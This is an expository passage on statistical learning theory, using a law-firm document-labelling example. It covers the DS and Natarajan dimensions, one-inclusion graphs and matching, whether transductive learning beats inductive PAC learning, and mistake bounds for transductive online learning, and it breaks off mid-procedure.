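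The *DS dimension*, named after Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, replaces the VC dimension, which no longer applies. It is the size of the largest set of points for which the class contains a suitable finite, non-empty collection of labellings. For every labelling in the collection and every point in the set, the collection must contain another labelling that differs only at that point. So if any one label is hidden, the other labels are not enough to determine it. With two possible labels, such a collection must contain every labelling of the points, so the DS dimension equals the VC dimension.

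*An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* (2026) gives an example with two points and six labellings:

$$(1,2),\; (3,2),\; (3,4),\; (5,4),\; (5,6),\; (1,6).$$

Each labelling differs from the next at one point, and the last differs from the first at one point, so the graph is a ring. Every labelling has one neighbour for each point, so the DS dimension is 2. The learner can make all the arrows run the same way round the ring, so each labelling has out-degree 1 and the error is 1/2.

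The older *Natarajan dimension* is stricter, requiring two possible labels for each point and all the combinations of them. Here, no two labels for the first document combine with two for the second in all four ways, so the Natarajan dimension is only 1. Brukhim and colleagues proved that a class is learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite, even with infinitely many labels. They also built a class with Natarajan dimension 1 that no algorithm can learn, as Charikar and Pabbaraju (2023) recount in *A Characterization of List Learnability*. The DS dimension of that class is therefore infinite.

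Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014) showed in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* that the average number of hyperedges per labelling in the densest part of the graph determines the best error to within a factor of two. They conjectured that this number is at most a constant times the DS dimension. Until 2026, the best general bounds on the number of labels a learner needs grew like the DS dimension to the power 1.5. Pabbaraju (2026) then proved the conjecture in a sharp form in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*. There are always at most $d_{DS}$ units of error per vertex, so the best learner's error in the hidden-label game is at most $d_{DS}/n$.

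The proof uses algebra where the proof for two labels used induction. Write the labels as numbers, and let $W$ be a finite set of labellings $(y_1, \dots, y_n)$. *An Optimal Sauer Lemma* shows that every function on $W$ is a combination of products of powers of the $y_i$, each involving at most $d_{DS}$ of the points. We can choose $|W|$ of these products that are linearly independent. Fix a point $i$. A product that does not involve $y_i$ has the same value on every labelling in a hyperedge for point $i$. If there are $N_i$ such hyperedges, counting those with one member, at most $N_i$ independent products can leave out $y_i$, so at least $|W| - N_i$ must involve it. But $|W| - N_i$ is exactly the number of units of error at point $i$. The total error over all points is therefore at most the sum, over the $|W|$ chosen products, of the number of points each involves, which is at most $d_{DS}\,|W|$.

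For the three *pension* documents, the products are $1$, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. Each point's label appears in one of these products, which gives the three units of error found above.

With many labels, the freedom to use a different rule for each test point becomes essential. In a class that Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz studied, each rule has a set $A$ containing half of all inputs. It labels every input in $A$ with the name of $A$ and every other input "other". If any visible label is a set's name, that name determines the whole rule. If every visible label is "other", a hidden-label learner can predict "other", which is wrong only when the hidden point is the only one in $A$, so its error is at most $1/n$. A proper learner must choose a particular set even when every visible label is "other", and the number of labeled examples it needs grows with the number of inputs.

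### When no rule is right

In the agnostic version, the adversary may label the points in any way, so every possible labelling is a vertex, whether or not the class produces it. The learner again chooses a direction for every edge. For each vertex, we subtract from its out-degree the number of points at which the best rule in the class disagrees with that labelling. The learner's excess error is the largest of these differences divided by $n$.

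The eight possible labellings of the three *pension* documents now form the corners of a cube, which has 12 edges. Thresholds produce four of these labellings. The other four (010, 100, 101 and 110) each differ from the nearest threshold labelling at one point. An excess error of 1/3 allows one outgoing arrow at each threshold corner and two at each of the others, 12 in all, which is just enough for the 12 edges. The edges can be directed within these limits, and even a randomized learner can't do better because its errors across the eight corners still total 12 units. The best excess error is therefore 1/3, compared with 1/4 in the realizable case.

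### Matching situations to labellings

Julian Asilis, Shaddin Dughmi and co-authors recast the choice of arrows as a matching problem, which Dughmi explains in detail. The left side of a graph contains every situation the learner may face, meaning $n$ labels with one replaced by a question mark. The right side contains the full labellings. An edge joins each situation to every labelling that fits it. A learner assigns each situation to one of the labellings joined to it, and it predicts the hidden label correctly in the situations it assigns to the true labelling.

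Each labelling is joined to $n$ situations, one for each hidden position. For an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the learner must assign at least $(1-\varepsilon)n$ of them to each labelling. The three *pension* documents produce nine situations, of which three are ambiguous. An error of 1/3 requires two situations for each of the four labellings, or eight in all, which is possible with nine. An error of zero would require 12, which is not.

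Philip Hall's marriage theorem of 1935 says exactly when such an assignment exists. Every group of labellings must have enough situations between them to meet the group's combined needs. For a learner that may toss coins, and so split a situation between labellings, the best possible error is

$$\varepsilon^* = 1 - \inf_{R}\; \frac{\text{number of situations that fit a labelling in } R}{n\,|R|},$$

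where $R$ ranges over all finite, non-empty sets of labellings. In the example, the whole set gives $1 - 9/12 = 1/4$. This formula is exact, whereas bounds in terms of the VC or DS dimension may be off by a constant factor. The price is that it is a separate calculation for every set of inputs, and a dimension is a single number. In the agnostic case, a labelling needs fewer situations, by the number of points at which the best rule disagrees with it.

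This calculation is impractical for a large archive. For a class of VC dimension $d$, the graph can have about $n^d$ vertices, and with 1,000 documents and $d = 10$ it can have more than $10^{23}$. The graph is therefore mainly a tool for proofs, though it does suggest practical algorithms. Asilis and co-authors used the matching problem to derive a near-optimal learner that minimises training error plus a penalty for complexity. The penalty may differ between test points, and the learner computes it from unlabelled inputs. Dughmi also points to an algorithm by Daskalakis and Golowich for two labels, which finds the answer for one situation without building the rest of the graph but needs an efficient ERM solver for the class.

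### Finite pieces of a problem

With infinitely many possible labels, the graph can be infinite, and Hall's condition is then not always enough. Suppose the right side has vertices 0, 1, 2, and so on, and the left side has 1, 2, 3, and so on. Each right vertex $i \ge 1$ is joined only to left vertex $i$, and right vertex 0 is joined to every left vertex. Any finite set of right vertices can be matched to distinct left vertices, but the whole right side can't, because matching right vertices 1, 2, 3, and so on leaves no left vertex for 0.

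The trouble is vertex 0, which has infinitely many neighbours. In the hidden-label game, each labelling has only $n$ situations, and Marshall Hall proved in 1948 that checking finite sets is enough for such graphs. Asilis, Devic and colleagues (2024) deduce in *Transductive Learning Is Compact* that a class is learnable to error $\varepsilon$ with $m$ points in the hidden-label game exactly when all its finite projections are. A *finite projection* of a class restricts its rules to finitely many inputs and keeps only finitely many of the resulting labellings. This equivalence, called *compactness*, holds with no loss of constants in both the realizable and the agnostic case.

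The result extends beyond classification to predicting real numbers with the usual distance as the loss, and to any continuous loss on a compact set of labels, but it does not cover every loss. Asilis and colleagues construct a set of labels with infinitely many "ordinary" labels at distance 2 from one another. Each finite group of ordinary labels also has a "hub" at distance 1 from every member of the group and distance 2 from all other ordinary labels. If the true label is one of finitely many, the learner can answer with a suitable hub and be off by at most 1. If the true label may be any label, every answer is at distance 2 from some possible true label. They prove that in the realizable case the gap is at most this factor of two when the loss is a distance, and they conjecture that larger gaps occur in the agnostic case.

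Compactness also depends on the learner being free to use rules outside the class, and it fails badly for proper learners. Ben-David and colleagues found a problem whose finite projections are all easy, but whose learnability can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of set theory.

### Doing well on several groups at once

A learner can have a low overall error but a high error on one client's letters. In the multi-group version of the game, the learner knows several groups of inputs, which may overlap. Its error on a group is the probability that the draw picks a point in that group and the learner labels it wrongly. In the graph, this error depends only on the arrows for points in the group. If the groups do not overlap, each edge affects the error on at most one group, so the learner can do as well on every group as if that group were the only one.

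*The price of multi-group transductive learning* shows that overlapping groups can raise the error a learner must make. For 11 groups, its construction is equivalent to the following. Eleven people have exchanged 55 letters, one for each pair, and each person's group consists of the ten letters that person sent or received. The learner knows that exactly one person, the exception, has an even number of relevant letters, and everyone else has an odd number.

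Suppose the draw hides the label of the letter between Ann and Bob. If neither is the exception, the visible labels determine the hidden one. If one of them is, the visible labels don't show which, and the hidden label depends on it. A learner that only needs to do well on Ann's letters can always guess that Ann is the exception, and is then wrong on at most one of them, an error of 1/55. But no learner can do this well on all 11 groups. Every labelling has ten ambiguous letters, all of them the exception's own, and each ambiguous letter adds one unit of error shared between two labellings. The average is therefore five units per labelling, so for some true labelling the error on the exception's own group is at least 5/55.

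With $g$ groups, the same construction multiplies the error on some group by at least $(g-1)/2$, provided that $n$ is at least $g(g-1)/2$. This factor therefore grows in proportion to the number of groups, up to about $\sqrt{n/2}$. The paper also gives algorithms that keep the factor below $g$ or $2\sqrt{n}$, whichever is smaller, so the upper and lower bounds match up to a constant. These results correct *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (Bergam, Deng and Hsu, March 2026), which argued that one learner could achieve the best rate for every group. That argument relies on a matching lemma that the example with the letters contradicts. The same three authors published the lower bound in October.

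The factor is much smaller if the points are drawn independently from a distribution and, for each group, some rule in the class labels that group correctly. An adversary who can choose only the distribution can't arrange 55 particular letters so that every ambiguity falls on one person. If the group to be checked is fixed before the draw, the factor is at most of order $\log n$. If an adversary picks the group after seeing the training data, the factor is between order $\log n$ and order $\log^2 n$. These bounds don't depend on the number of groups.

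## Is labelling a known test set easier than learning a general rule?

A transductive learner seems to have the easier job. It has to produce 900 labels, while an inductive learner has to find a rule that works on unseen documents. It also has the test inputs, which it can ignore. If the test documents are drawn independently from the same source as the training documents, a transductive learner can run any inductive method, apply the resulting rule to the test set, and have the same error on average. So its best possible average error can't be higher than an inductive learner's, and the question is how much lower it can be.

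Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz answered this for yes-or-no labels in the realizable case by comparing *minimax* errors. A learner's worst-case error is its average test error on the full sample that is hardest for it, and the minimax error is the lowest worst-case error any learner can achieve. For a class of VC dimension $d$ and $m$ labelled examples, the minimax error shrinks like $d/m$ for induction, and they proved that it can't shrink any faster for transduction.

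### A pile that defeats every learner

Suppose the law firm's class has $d = 10$, so its rules can label some ten texts in every possible way. An adversary fills the pile of 1,000 documents with ten copies of each of nine of these texts and 910 copies of the tenth. The adversary then tosses a coin for each text and gives all its copies the resulting label. Some rule in the class labels the whole pile correctly, however the coins land.

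The lawyer reads 100 documents at random. All ten copies of a given rare text end up in the test set with probability 34.7%. On average, about three of the nine rare texts go unread in this way, with about 31 copies in total. The learner knows which texts the pile contains and how many copies of each, but the label of an unread text is still a coin toss. So every learner averages at least 15.6 errors, or 1.7% of the test set. This is an average over the coin tosses, so for every learner there is some labelling on which it does at least this badly.

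The number of copies matters. With only one copy of each rare text, the same argument gives about four errors, because an unread text costs the learner at most one document. With a hundred copies of each, the lawyer would almost certainly read every text. About $n/m$ copies is a good compromise, and the average error is then a constant times $(d-1)/m$. Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz proved that, when $\max(9, d-1) \le m \le u$,

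$$\min_{\text{learners}}\;\max_{\text{full samples}}\;\mathbb{E}[R_u] \;\ge\; \frac{d-1}{16m},$$

where the maximum is over realizable full samples. For the firm, this is 0.56%.

They also proved that achieving a test error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ requires at least on the order of $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ labels. The $\ln(1/\delta)$ term arises because, if copies of a single text make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the pile, the lawyer labels none of them with probability about $e^{-m\varepsilon}$.

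In the i.i.d. setting the lower bound is $\frac{d-1}{2em}\left(1 - \frac1m\right)$, which equals the best lower bound they knew for ordinary supervised learning. The minimax error of semi-supervised learning lies between those of transductive and supervised learning, so extra unlabelled data can't improve its worst-case rate either. (The situation is different in online learning, where seeing the inputs in advance can reduce the worst-case number of mistakes.)

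### Learners that ignore the other test inputs

The one-inclusion learner, which predicts a single hidden label, has an error within a constant factor of this lower bound for any number of test points. The firm can run it on the 100 labelled documents plus one test document at a time, ignoring the other 899. Because the split is random, each of these 101 documents is equally likely to be the one with the hidden label. The learner's average test error is therefore at most $d/(m+1)$, or 9.9% for $d = 10$ and $m = 100$. This puts the firm's minimax error between 1.7% and 9.9%, so using the 900 inputs together could lower the worst-case error by at most a factor of about six.

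ERM also ignores the test inputs, and its error bound exceeds $d/m$ by only a logarithmic factor. Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz left open whether the logarithm could be removed. They noted that the known counterexample for independent draws does not carry over directly, because it relies on drawing the same value more than once. However, putting copies of a value in the pile has the same effect.

Suppose 20,000 documents consist of 2,000 form letters in ten copies each, all irrelevant, and the class allows any rule that calls at most two letters relevant, so $d = 2$. After the lawyer reads a random half of the pile, about two letters on average have all ten copies in the test set. ERM may pick the rule that calls those two relevant, since it fits every visible label. It then makes 20 errors in 10,000, or 0.2%, which is ten times $d/m$. The factor of ten is the number of copies, which the adversary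 can make grow like $\ln m$ in larger piles. So the logarithmic factor is unavoidable for some ERM learners, and a learner that matches the lower bound has to choose more carefully among the rules that fit.

### From a low average to high confidence

A learner with an average error of $d/(m+1)$ can be perfect most of the time and very inaccurate occasionally. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds $c$ times its average with probability at most $1/c$, so the average guarantees with 95% confidence only that the error is at most 20 times as large. Manfred Warmuth conjectured that the one-inclusion learner always does much better than this. In 2023 Ishaq Aden-Ali and co-authors refuted the conjecture by constructing one-inclusion learners that have the best possible average error but no better high-confidence guarantee than Markov's inequality gives.

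Yang describes two ways to get a learner that has both. One is to shuffle the training documents, train a one-inclusion learner on each initial stretch of between $m/2$ and $m-1$ documents, and take a majority vote. The other is to turn the random split into independent draws, so that existing PAC theorems apply:

1. Shuffle the training documents, and let $k$ be the number used so far, starting from zero.
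2. With probability $k/n$, pick one of the $k$ used documents again at random. Otherwise take the next unused one.
3. Repeat until there are $m$ picks, then train an optimal PAC learner on them. Steve Hanneke's learner, which takes a majority vote among rules fitted to overlapping parts of its training data, is one example.

Over the random split and the shuffling, the picks have exactly the same distribution as $m$ independent draws from all $n$ documents, including those in the test set. In a sequence of independent draws, each new document is equally likely to be any document not yet drawn. Because the split is random, an unused training document meets this condition, so the learner never needs a test label. For the law firm, the 100 picks include about 95 different documents, so about five of the lawyer's labels go unused.

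The PAC theorem then bounds the error on the full sample. The test error is at most $n/u$ times as large, which is at most double when $u \ge m$. So, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_u \le C\,\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{m} .$$

This matches the lower bound up to the constant, so it settles the rate. The constant in the proof is about 8,800, so for $d = 2$ and 95% confidence the bound is above 100% until there are about 44,000 labels, and a firm with 100 labels gets no useful guarantee from it.

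### Converting learners in the realizable case

The hidden-label model and the PAC model lead to the same rate $d/m$. In the realizable case, a good learner for either model also yields a good learner for the other, and Dughmi explains both conversions.

A PAC learner can play the hidden-label game by training on $n$ random draws, with replacement, from the $n-1$ visible points and applying its rule to the hidden point. To bound its error, suppose the draws came from all $n$ points instead. The PAC guarantee applies to the uniform distribution on these points, so if the learner has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, its average error on a random one of the $n$ points is at most $\varepsilon + \delta$. The $n$ draws miss the hidden point with probability about $1/e$, and when they do, they are distributed as in the game. Since errors can't be negative, the average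 error in those cases is at most about $e$ times the overall average. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 1\%$, the hidden-label error is at most about 5.4%.

In the other direction, suppose a hidden-label learner has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on every set of $n$ points. If $n-1$ labelled examples and one test point are drawn independently from the same distribution, any of the $n$ points could equally well have been the test point, so the average error is at most $\varepsilon$. Training on several separate batches turns this average into a high-confidence guarantee. By Markov's inequality, each batch gives a rule with error above $2\varepsilon$ at most half the time, so with six batches the chance that all the rules are that bad is at most 1 in 64. A small hold-out set of labelled examples then identifies a good rule.

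This takes $O(n\ln(1/\delta))$ labelled examples. A more economical construction uses the same examples in many training runs and needs only

$$n + O\!\left(\frac1\varepsilon \ln\frac1\delta\right)$$

examples when the loss is a distance, as the 0–1 loss is. High confidence then costs an added term instead of a multiple of $n$.

### Why the agnostic case is harder

Both conversions rely on the error being non-negative. In the agnostic case, the guarantee is on excess error, which can be negative because a learner allowed to use rules outside the class can beat the best rule in it.

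Even with an average excess error of 1%, 99% of the batches could in principle have an excess just above 2%, if a large negative excess in the remaining 1% pulled the average down. Markov's inequality, adapted to this case, guarantees only about a 1% chance that a batch is good. The firm would need about 420 batches instead of six to be equally sure of getting a good one.

The conversion from PAC learning can fail completely. Suppose the best rule in the class is wrong on 40% of 1,000 documents. A learner that draws 1,000 times with replacement sees about 63% of the documents. If it labels those correctly and the rest incorrectly, its error on a random document is about 37%, 3 points lower than the best rule's. In the hidden-label game, the hidden document is never in the learner's sample, so the learner is always wrong and its excess error is 60 points.

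One fix is to play the game with $n/\varepsilon$ points while still drawing only $n$ of them. The learner then sees a given document with probability about $\varepsilon$, so memorising labels can't hide much of its error. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, this raises the number of labelled points from 1,000 to 100,000. In April 2025, Dughmi still considered it plausible that some agnostic problems need $1/\varepsilon$ times as many labels in the hidden-label model as in the PAC model, at least when there are more than two possible labels.

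### Two labels

Dughmi, Kalayci and York (2025), in *Is Transductive Learning Equivalent to PAC Learning?*, showed that a good agnostic hidden-label learner can be turned into a good agnostic PAC learner using few extra examples. When the loss is a distance, the number of extra examples is of order $\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon\delta}$. For yes-or-no labels, they also proved the converse, that the hidden-label game is essentially no harder than PAC learning.

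Their proof of the converse shows that the hardest labels for the learner are independent coin tosses. On such labels every learner is wrong half the time on average, while the best rule in the class, chosen with all the labels in view, fits some of the noise. For 1,000 documents that each mention *pension* a different number of times, the best threshold is wrong on about 475, so every learner has an average excess error of at least 2.5%. Dughmi, Kalayci and York show that a suitable randomised learner has an average excess error no greater than this on any labelling. In general the lowest achievable excess error is half the Rademacher complexity of the class, computed as an average of signs over the $n$ points, and it is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, as in the PAC model.

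A simple learner comes within a factor of two of this. It keeps each visible label with probability 1/2, fits the best rule in the class to the labels it kept, and applies that rule to the hidden point. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, prove a bound that implies this factor of two. For the 1,000 documents, the learner's excess error is at most about 5%.

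Ignoring some labels at random helps because the hidden point is then one of many points that did not affect the choice of rule. In the earlier example of ten documents, five of them relevant, ERM with only the two constant rules is always wrong. If the learner ignores each visible label with probability 1/2, it is wrong 62% of the time.

Mathiasen and colleagues use the same random halves to build a sharper learner. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share $L$ of the points, its excess error is at most

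$$120\sqrt{\frac{dL}{n}} + 7202\,\frac{d}{n} .$$

When $L = 0$ this gives the realizable rate $d/n$, and when $L$ is a constant it gives the agnostic rate $\sqrt{d/n}$. They then convert this learner into a PAC learner whose excess error matches the known lower bound, up to a constant, at every value of $L$. Whether any PAC learner could do this had been an open question. The constant is $2 \times 10^8$, so the result again concerns the rate.

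### Many labels

With more than two labels, Dewasurendra (2026), in *Two Dimensions Govern Agnostic Multiclass Transduction*, proved that the best excess error in the hidden-label model is, up to logarithms and constants,

$$\frac{d_{DS}}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{d_N}{n}} .$$

Here $d_{DS}$ is the DS dimension, which governs the realizable case, and $d_N$ is the stricter Natarajan dimension, which counts only points where the class produces every combination of two labels per point. If $d_N = 1$ and $d_{DS} = 100$, both terms are 1% at $n = 10{,}000$, and the square-root term dominates for larger $n$. Agnostic PAC learning follows the same formula, so classification does not have the suspected gap of $1/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors.

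The square root is unavoidable for the same reason as with two labels. Suppose the class can label ten texts in all $2^{10}$ ways of choosing between two subjects for each text. The pile holds 100 copies of each text, and a coin toss decides the subject of each copy. Knowing the subjects of all the other copies doesn't help the learner predict the hidden one, so it errs at least half the time. The best rule gives each text its majority subject and errs about 46% of the time, so the learner's excess error is at least about 4 percentage points.

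#### Ignoring some of the visible labels

For the upper bound, Dewasurendra's learner picks three random blocks of visible points, $A$, $B$ and $C$, each with a quarter of the $n$ points, and ignores the other visible labels. With 1,000 documents, it uses 750 labels and ignores 249. This is equivalent to first picking the blocks from all 1,000 documents and then hiding the label of a random one of the other 250, because each choice of three blocks and a hidden document outside them has the same probability under both procedures. The learner's average error on the hidden document is therefore its average error on a block of 250 documents that played no part in training.

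Keeping every label would remove this protection. As with the boxes, ERM can be wrong every time, even with a list of only $n+1$ rules, if the list consists of a perfect rule and, for each document, a rule that is wrong only on that document.

Each block has its own task:

1. From $A$, build a finite list of rules by running a realizable learner's reconstruction step on every small group of examples. For the best rule in the class, whichever it is, some rule on the list is correct on every document in $A$ that the best rule gets right. It also gets right most of the documents outside $A$ on which the best rule is correct.
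2. Go through $B$ one document at a time and pick a rule from the list for each. Rules gain weight when they are right about a document on which all earlier picks were wrong, so later picks tend to cover what is missing. The picked rules give each document a *menu* of at most 250 possible labels.
3. Use $C$ to find a rule that does at least as well as the best rule in the class, counting only errors on documents whose correct label is on their menu. Apply that rule to the hidden document.

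Errors that occur because the correct label is missing from the menu contribute $d_{DS}/n$. Choosing among the labels on the menu contributes $\sqrt{d_N/n}$, because short menus make the problem behave as if there were few labels.

The proven upper bound multiplies the first term by $\ln^2(en)$ and the second by $\sqrt{\ln^3(en)}$, not counting constants. At $n = 1{,}000$ these factors are about 63 and 22, so the bound is useless for the firm even if $d_N = 1$. Dewasurendra doesn't give a conversion for every bounded loss, so the equivalence remains open for many problems other than classification.

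### When unlabelled data do improve the rate

A minimax result concerns the worst pile, and few archives consist of nine rare texts with coin-toss labels. A firm that expects better than the worst case can ask whether, under some natural restriction on the data, unlabelled documents make the error fall faster as the number of labels grows. Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, studied this question for semi-supervised learning. For a fair comparison, they test learners with and without unlabelled data on the same fixed family of distributions, and they let the number of unlabelled points depend only on the number of labels.

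In one of their examples, put in the law firm's terms, a source sends only two form letters, A and B. Letter A makes up a share $p$ of the documents. Each copy of A is relevant with probability $p$, and each copy of B with probability $1-p$. The best rule calls the more common letter relevant, so the learner only has to count letters. If $p$ is close to 1/2, the learner may pick the wrong letter, but this adds little error. With $m$ labelled and $u$ unlabelled documents, the excess error is of order $1/\sqrt{m+u}$, compared with $1/\sqrt m$ for the best learner without unlabelled documents. It falls to order $1/m$ when $u = m^2$. Counting uses only the inputs, so it works just as well when the unlabelled documents are the test set.

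This depends on a close link between inputs and labels. Suppose the more common letter is still more likely to be relevant, but how much more likely does not depend on $p$. A learner that knew $p$ exactly would know the best rule without any labels. But if $p$ is 50.0001%, even a large pile may not show which letter is more common, and choosing the wrong one can now add a lot of error. Göpfert and colleagues show that the worst-case rate remains $1/\sqrt m$, however many unlabelled points the learner gets for each $m$. Results that assume exact knowledge of the input distribution can therefore be misleading about any finite pile.

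Labels are unnecessary in the counting example, so the paper also constructs a case in which the learner needs both labelled and unlabelled data. Half of the documents come from the two-letter source and half from an ordinary realizable problem. Without unlabelled data the error falls like $1/\sqrt m$, and with at least $m^2$ unlabelled points it falls like $1/m$. More unlabelled data can't improve this rate, because learning the realizable half requires labels.

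The law firm has $m = 100$ labelled documents and 900 unlabelled ones, far fewer than $m^2 = 10{,}000$. A learner with all 1,000 labels could ignore 900 of the labels, so the best such learner does at least as well as one with 100 labels and 900 unlabelled documents. If the best error without unlabelled data is proportional to $1/\sqrt m$, the unlabelled documents can reduce it by a factor of at most $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. For the same reason, a better rate requires the number of unlabelled points to grow faster than the number of labels.

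Without a link between inputs and labels, the possible gains are smaller but not always negligible. Göpfert and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Malte Darnstädt and co-authors that, for realizable problems, knowing the input distribution reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor of order $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. They also cite a 2019 result by Alexander Golovnev and co-authors, who found classes for which the number falls by a factor of order $d$ on some input distributions. This is compatible with the minimax result because the worst distributions for a learner who knows the inputs are as hard as the worst ones for a learner who does not.

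### When the answer must be a rule from the class

All the equivalences above assume that the learner can use any rule. Dughmi points out that they fail for proper learners, which must choose a rule from the class. For these learners, knowing the test inputs can make a very large difference.

In the earlier class, each rule labels a set of half the possible documents with the set's name and all others "other". If there are two million possible documents and the source draws evenly from the million outside the true set, the lawyer labels every document "other". A proper inductive learner must still output a rule with a set of a million documents. The labels show only that the true set excludes the 100 documents the learner has seen, so if the true set was chosen at random, the learner's rule will be wrong on about half of the source's documents.

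A proper transductive learner can choose a set that contains none of the 1,000 documents in the pile, and so label all 900 test documents "other". Every label is right if the pile has no documents from the true set. Even if it has some, the labelling "all other" was available before the random split, so if it fits all 100 of the lawyer's labels, the exact count limits it to 28 test errors at 95% confidence. The rule the learner outputs is still wrong on about half of the source's future documents.

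## What does a learner gain from seeing a sequence of test points in advance?

So far the learner has had all its labels before giving any answers. In *online learning*, a label arrives after each answer. The law firm's program would guess whether a document is relevant, and the lawyer would read it and give the correct label before the program moved on to the next one. The firm would count the program's mistakes. Nick Littlestone introduced this model in 1987, and its guarantees do not depend on chance. An adversary picks the documents, their order and their labels, though in the realizable case the labels must fit some rule in the class. A *mistake bound* is a limit on the learner's mistakes that holds whatever the adversary does.

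In ordinary online learning, the learner sees each document only when its turn comes. In *transductive online learning*, it sees the whole unlabelled sequence at the start. Ben-David, Kushilevitz and Mansour (1997), in *Online Learning Versus Offline Learning*, called this the off-line model. Hanneke, Moran and Shafer (2023), in *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning*, give the example of an airport that knows its flight schedule and must decide each day whether to bring in extra passport officers, without knowing which days will be busy.

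### Thresholds on a line

Suppose each document has a score between 0 and 1, and a document is relevant if its score is at least some unknown cut-off. In the ordinary game, the adversary can make the learner wrong every time. It first shows a document with score 0.5. If the learner predicts "relevant", the adversary labels it "irrelevant", which puts the cut-off above 0.5, and shows 0.75 next. If the learner predicts "irrelevant", the adversary labels it "relevant" and shows 0.25 next. Each label halves the range of possible cut-offs but never empties it, so the learner can make 1,000 mistakes on 1,000 documents.

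If the learner sees all 1,000 scores first, it can list every possible labelling, at most 1,001 in total. It then uses the *halving* strategy, which gives each document the label that most of the remaining labellings give it. Every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining labellings, so successive mistakes leave at most 500, 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1. The learner therefore makes at most 9 mistakes.

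No learner can guarantee fewer than nine mistakes. The adversary can announce the scores 1/2, then 1/4 and 3/4, then 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, and so on for nine batches, or 511 documents. Each batch contains a score between the highest irrelevant score and the lowest relevant one so far. Either label is possible for that score, so the adversary can make the learner's guess wrong once in every batch.

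Halving does not use the order of the documents, so knowing which scores will appear is enough here. Hanneke, Moran and Shafer note that researchers use "transductive online learning" for both a known sequence and a known set. Their own results are for a known sequence.

### The Littlestone dimension

The best mistake bound in the ordinary game equals the *Littlestone dimension*, $D$. The class *shatters* a complete binary tree, with an input at every node and branches labelled 0 and 1, if for every path from top to bottom some rule in the class gives all the labels on that path. $D$ is the largest number of levels in a tree that the class shatters. An adversary can force $D$ mistakes by starting at the top of such a tree and always taking the branch that contradicts the learner's prediction.

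Littlestone's learner never makes more than $D$ mistakes. For each input, it splits the remaining rules into those that answer 0 and those that answer 1, and predicts the answer of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups cannot both have dimension $D$, because putting the input above their two trees would then make a tree with $D+1$ levels. So every mistake lowers the dimension by at least one.

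If a class can label $d$ points in every possible way, it shatters a tree of depth $d$ that has one of those points at every node of each level, so $D$ is never smaller than the VC dimension $d$. For thresholds on scores between 0 and 1, $d = 1$ but $D$ is infinite.

When only finitely many inputs are possible, $D$ is finite, but its exact value can be hard to find. Daga and Ramu (2026) calculated it in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* for rules that call a document relevant if its score lies in a certain range. With 1,000 possible scores, their formula gives an optimum of 18 mistakes. The obvious strategy is to wait for a relevant document and then search for each end of the range by halving. For about half of the possible numbers of scores below 100,000, an adversary can make this strategy err one more time than the optimum.

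### Three growth rates

Hanneke, Moran and Shafer proved that, with two labels and a known sequence of $n$ inputs, the optimal number of mistakes can grow in only three ways, so no hypothesis class has a number that grows like $\sqrt n$ or $\log\log n$.

| VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | Optimal mistakes, sequence known | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Infinite | $n$ | Every labelling of an unlimited supply of inputs |
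| Finite | Infinite | Order $\log n$ | Thresholds on scores: $\lfloor\log_2(n+1)\rfloor$ |
| Finite | Finite | At most a constant | At most two documents are relevant: 2 |

If the VC dimension is infinite, the adversary can list $n$ points that the class labels in every possible way, then contradict every guess. If the VC dimension is a finite number $d$, Sauer's lemma limits the list of labellings to $(en/d)^d$, so the halving algorithm makes at most $d\log_2(en/d)$ mistakes. For upright rectangles and 1,000 documents, this bound is 37. In the last row, the learner predicts "irrelevant" every time. More generally, Littlestone's learner makes at most $D$ mistakes whether or not it knows the sequence.

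The lower bound in the middle row uses a theorem from mathematical logic, which says that a class of Littlestone dimension $D$ contains a threshold pattern of length at least $\lfloor\log_2 D\rfloor$. A threshold pattern of length $k$ consists of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and rules $h_1, \dots, h_k$ in the class such that $h_i$ gives label 1 to exactly the first $i$ inputs. If $D$ is infinite, the class contains patterns of any length, and the adversary can present the inputs of one in the same halving order as the scores.

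In the agnostic case, the learner has to randomise, and the adversary must choose each label before seeing the learner's prediction. When the learner knows the sequence, its expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best rule by between order $\sqrt{dn}$ and order $\sqrt{dn\ln(n/d)}$. In the ordinary game this excess is of order $\sqrt{Dn}$, so for thresholds on scores it grows in proportion to $n$.

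### How much a finite class can gain

For classes with finite $D$, the trichotomy does not give the size of the constant. Some classes gain nothing from a known sequence. For example, the class of all labellings of $D$ points forces $D$ mistakes whether or not the learner knows the sequence. The best lower bound for all classes rose from order $\log\log D$ in 1995 to $\sqrt{\log D}$ in 1997 and $\log D$ in 2023, while the largest known gain was for a class that still forced $\frac23 D$ mistakes. *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* (Chase, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) closed the gap by proving that every class forces at least order $\sqrt D$ mistakes and that, for every $D$, some class forces no more than that order.

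#### Counting the remaining rules

The lower bound needs an adversary that sometimes passes up a chance to force a mistake, like the one Chase and colleagues use. If all but one of the remaining rules label a document irrelevant and the learner predicts the same, the adversary could force a mistake by answering "relevant". But only one rule would then remain, so the adversary could not force any more mistakes.

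1. Take a shattered tree with $D$ levels and keep $2^D$ rules, one for each path. Removing the other rules can only help the learner.
2. For each input, compute the share of remaining rules that give it label 1. If the share is between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$, contradict the learner. Otherwise, reveal the majority's label.
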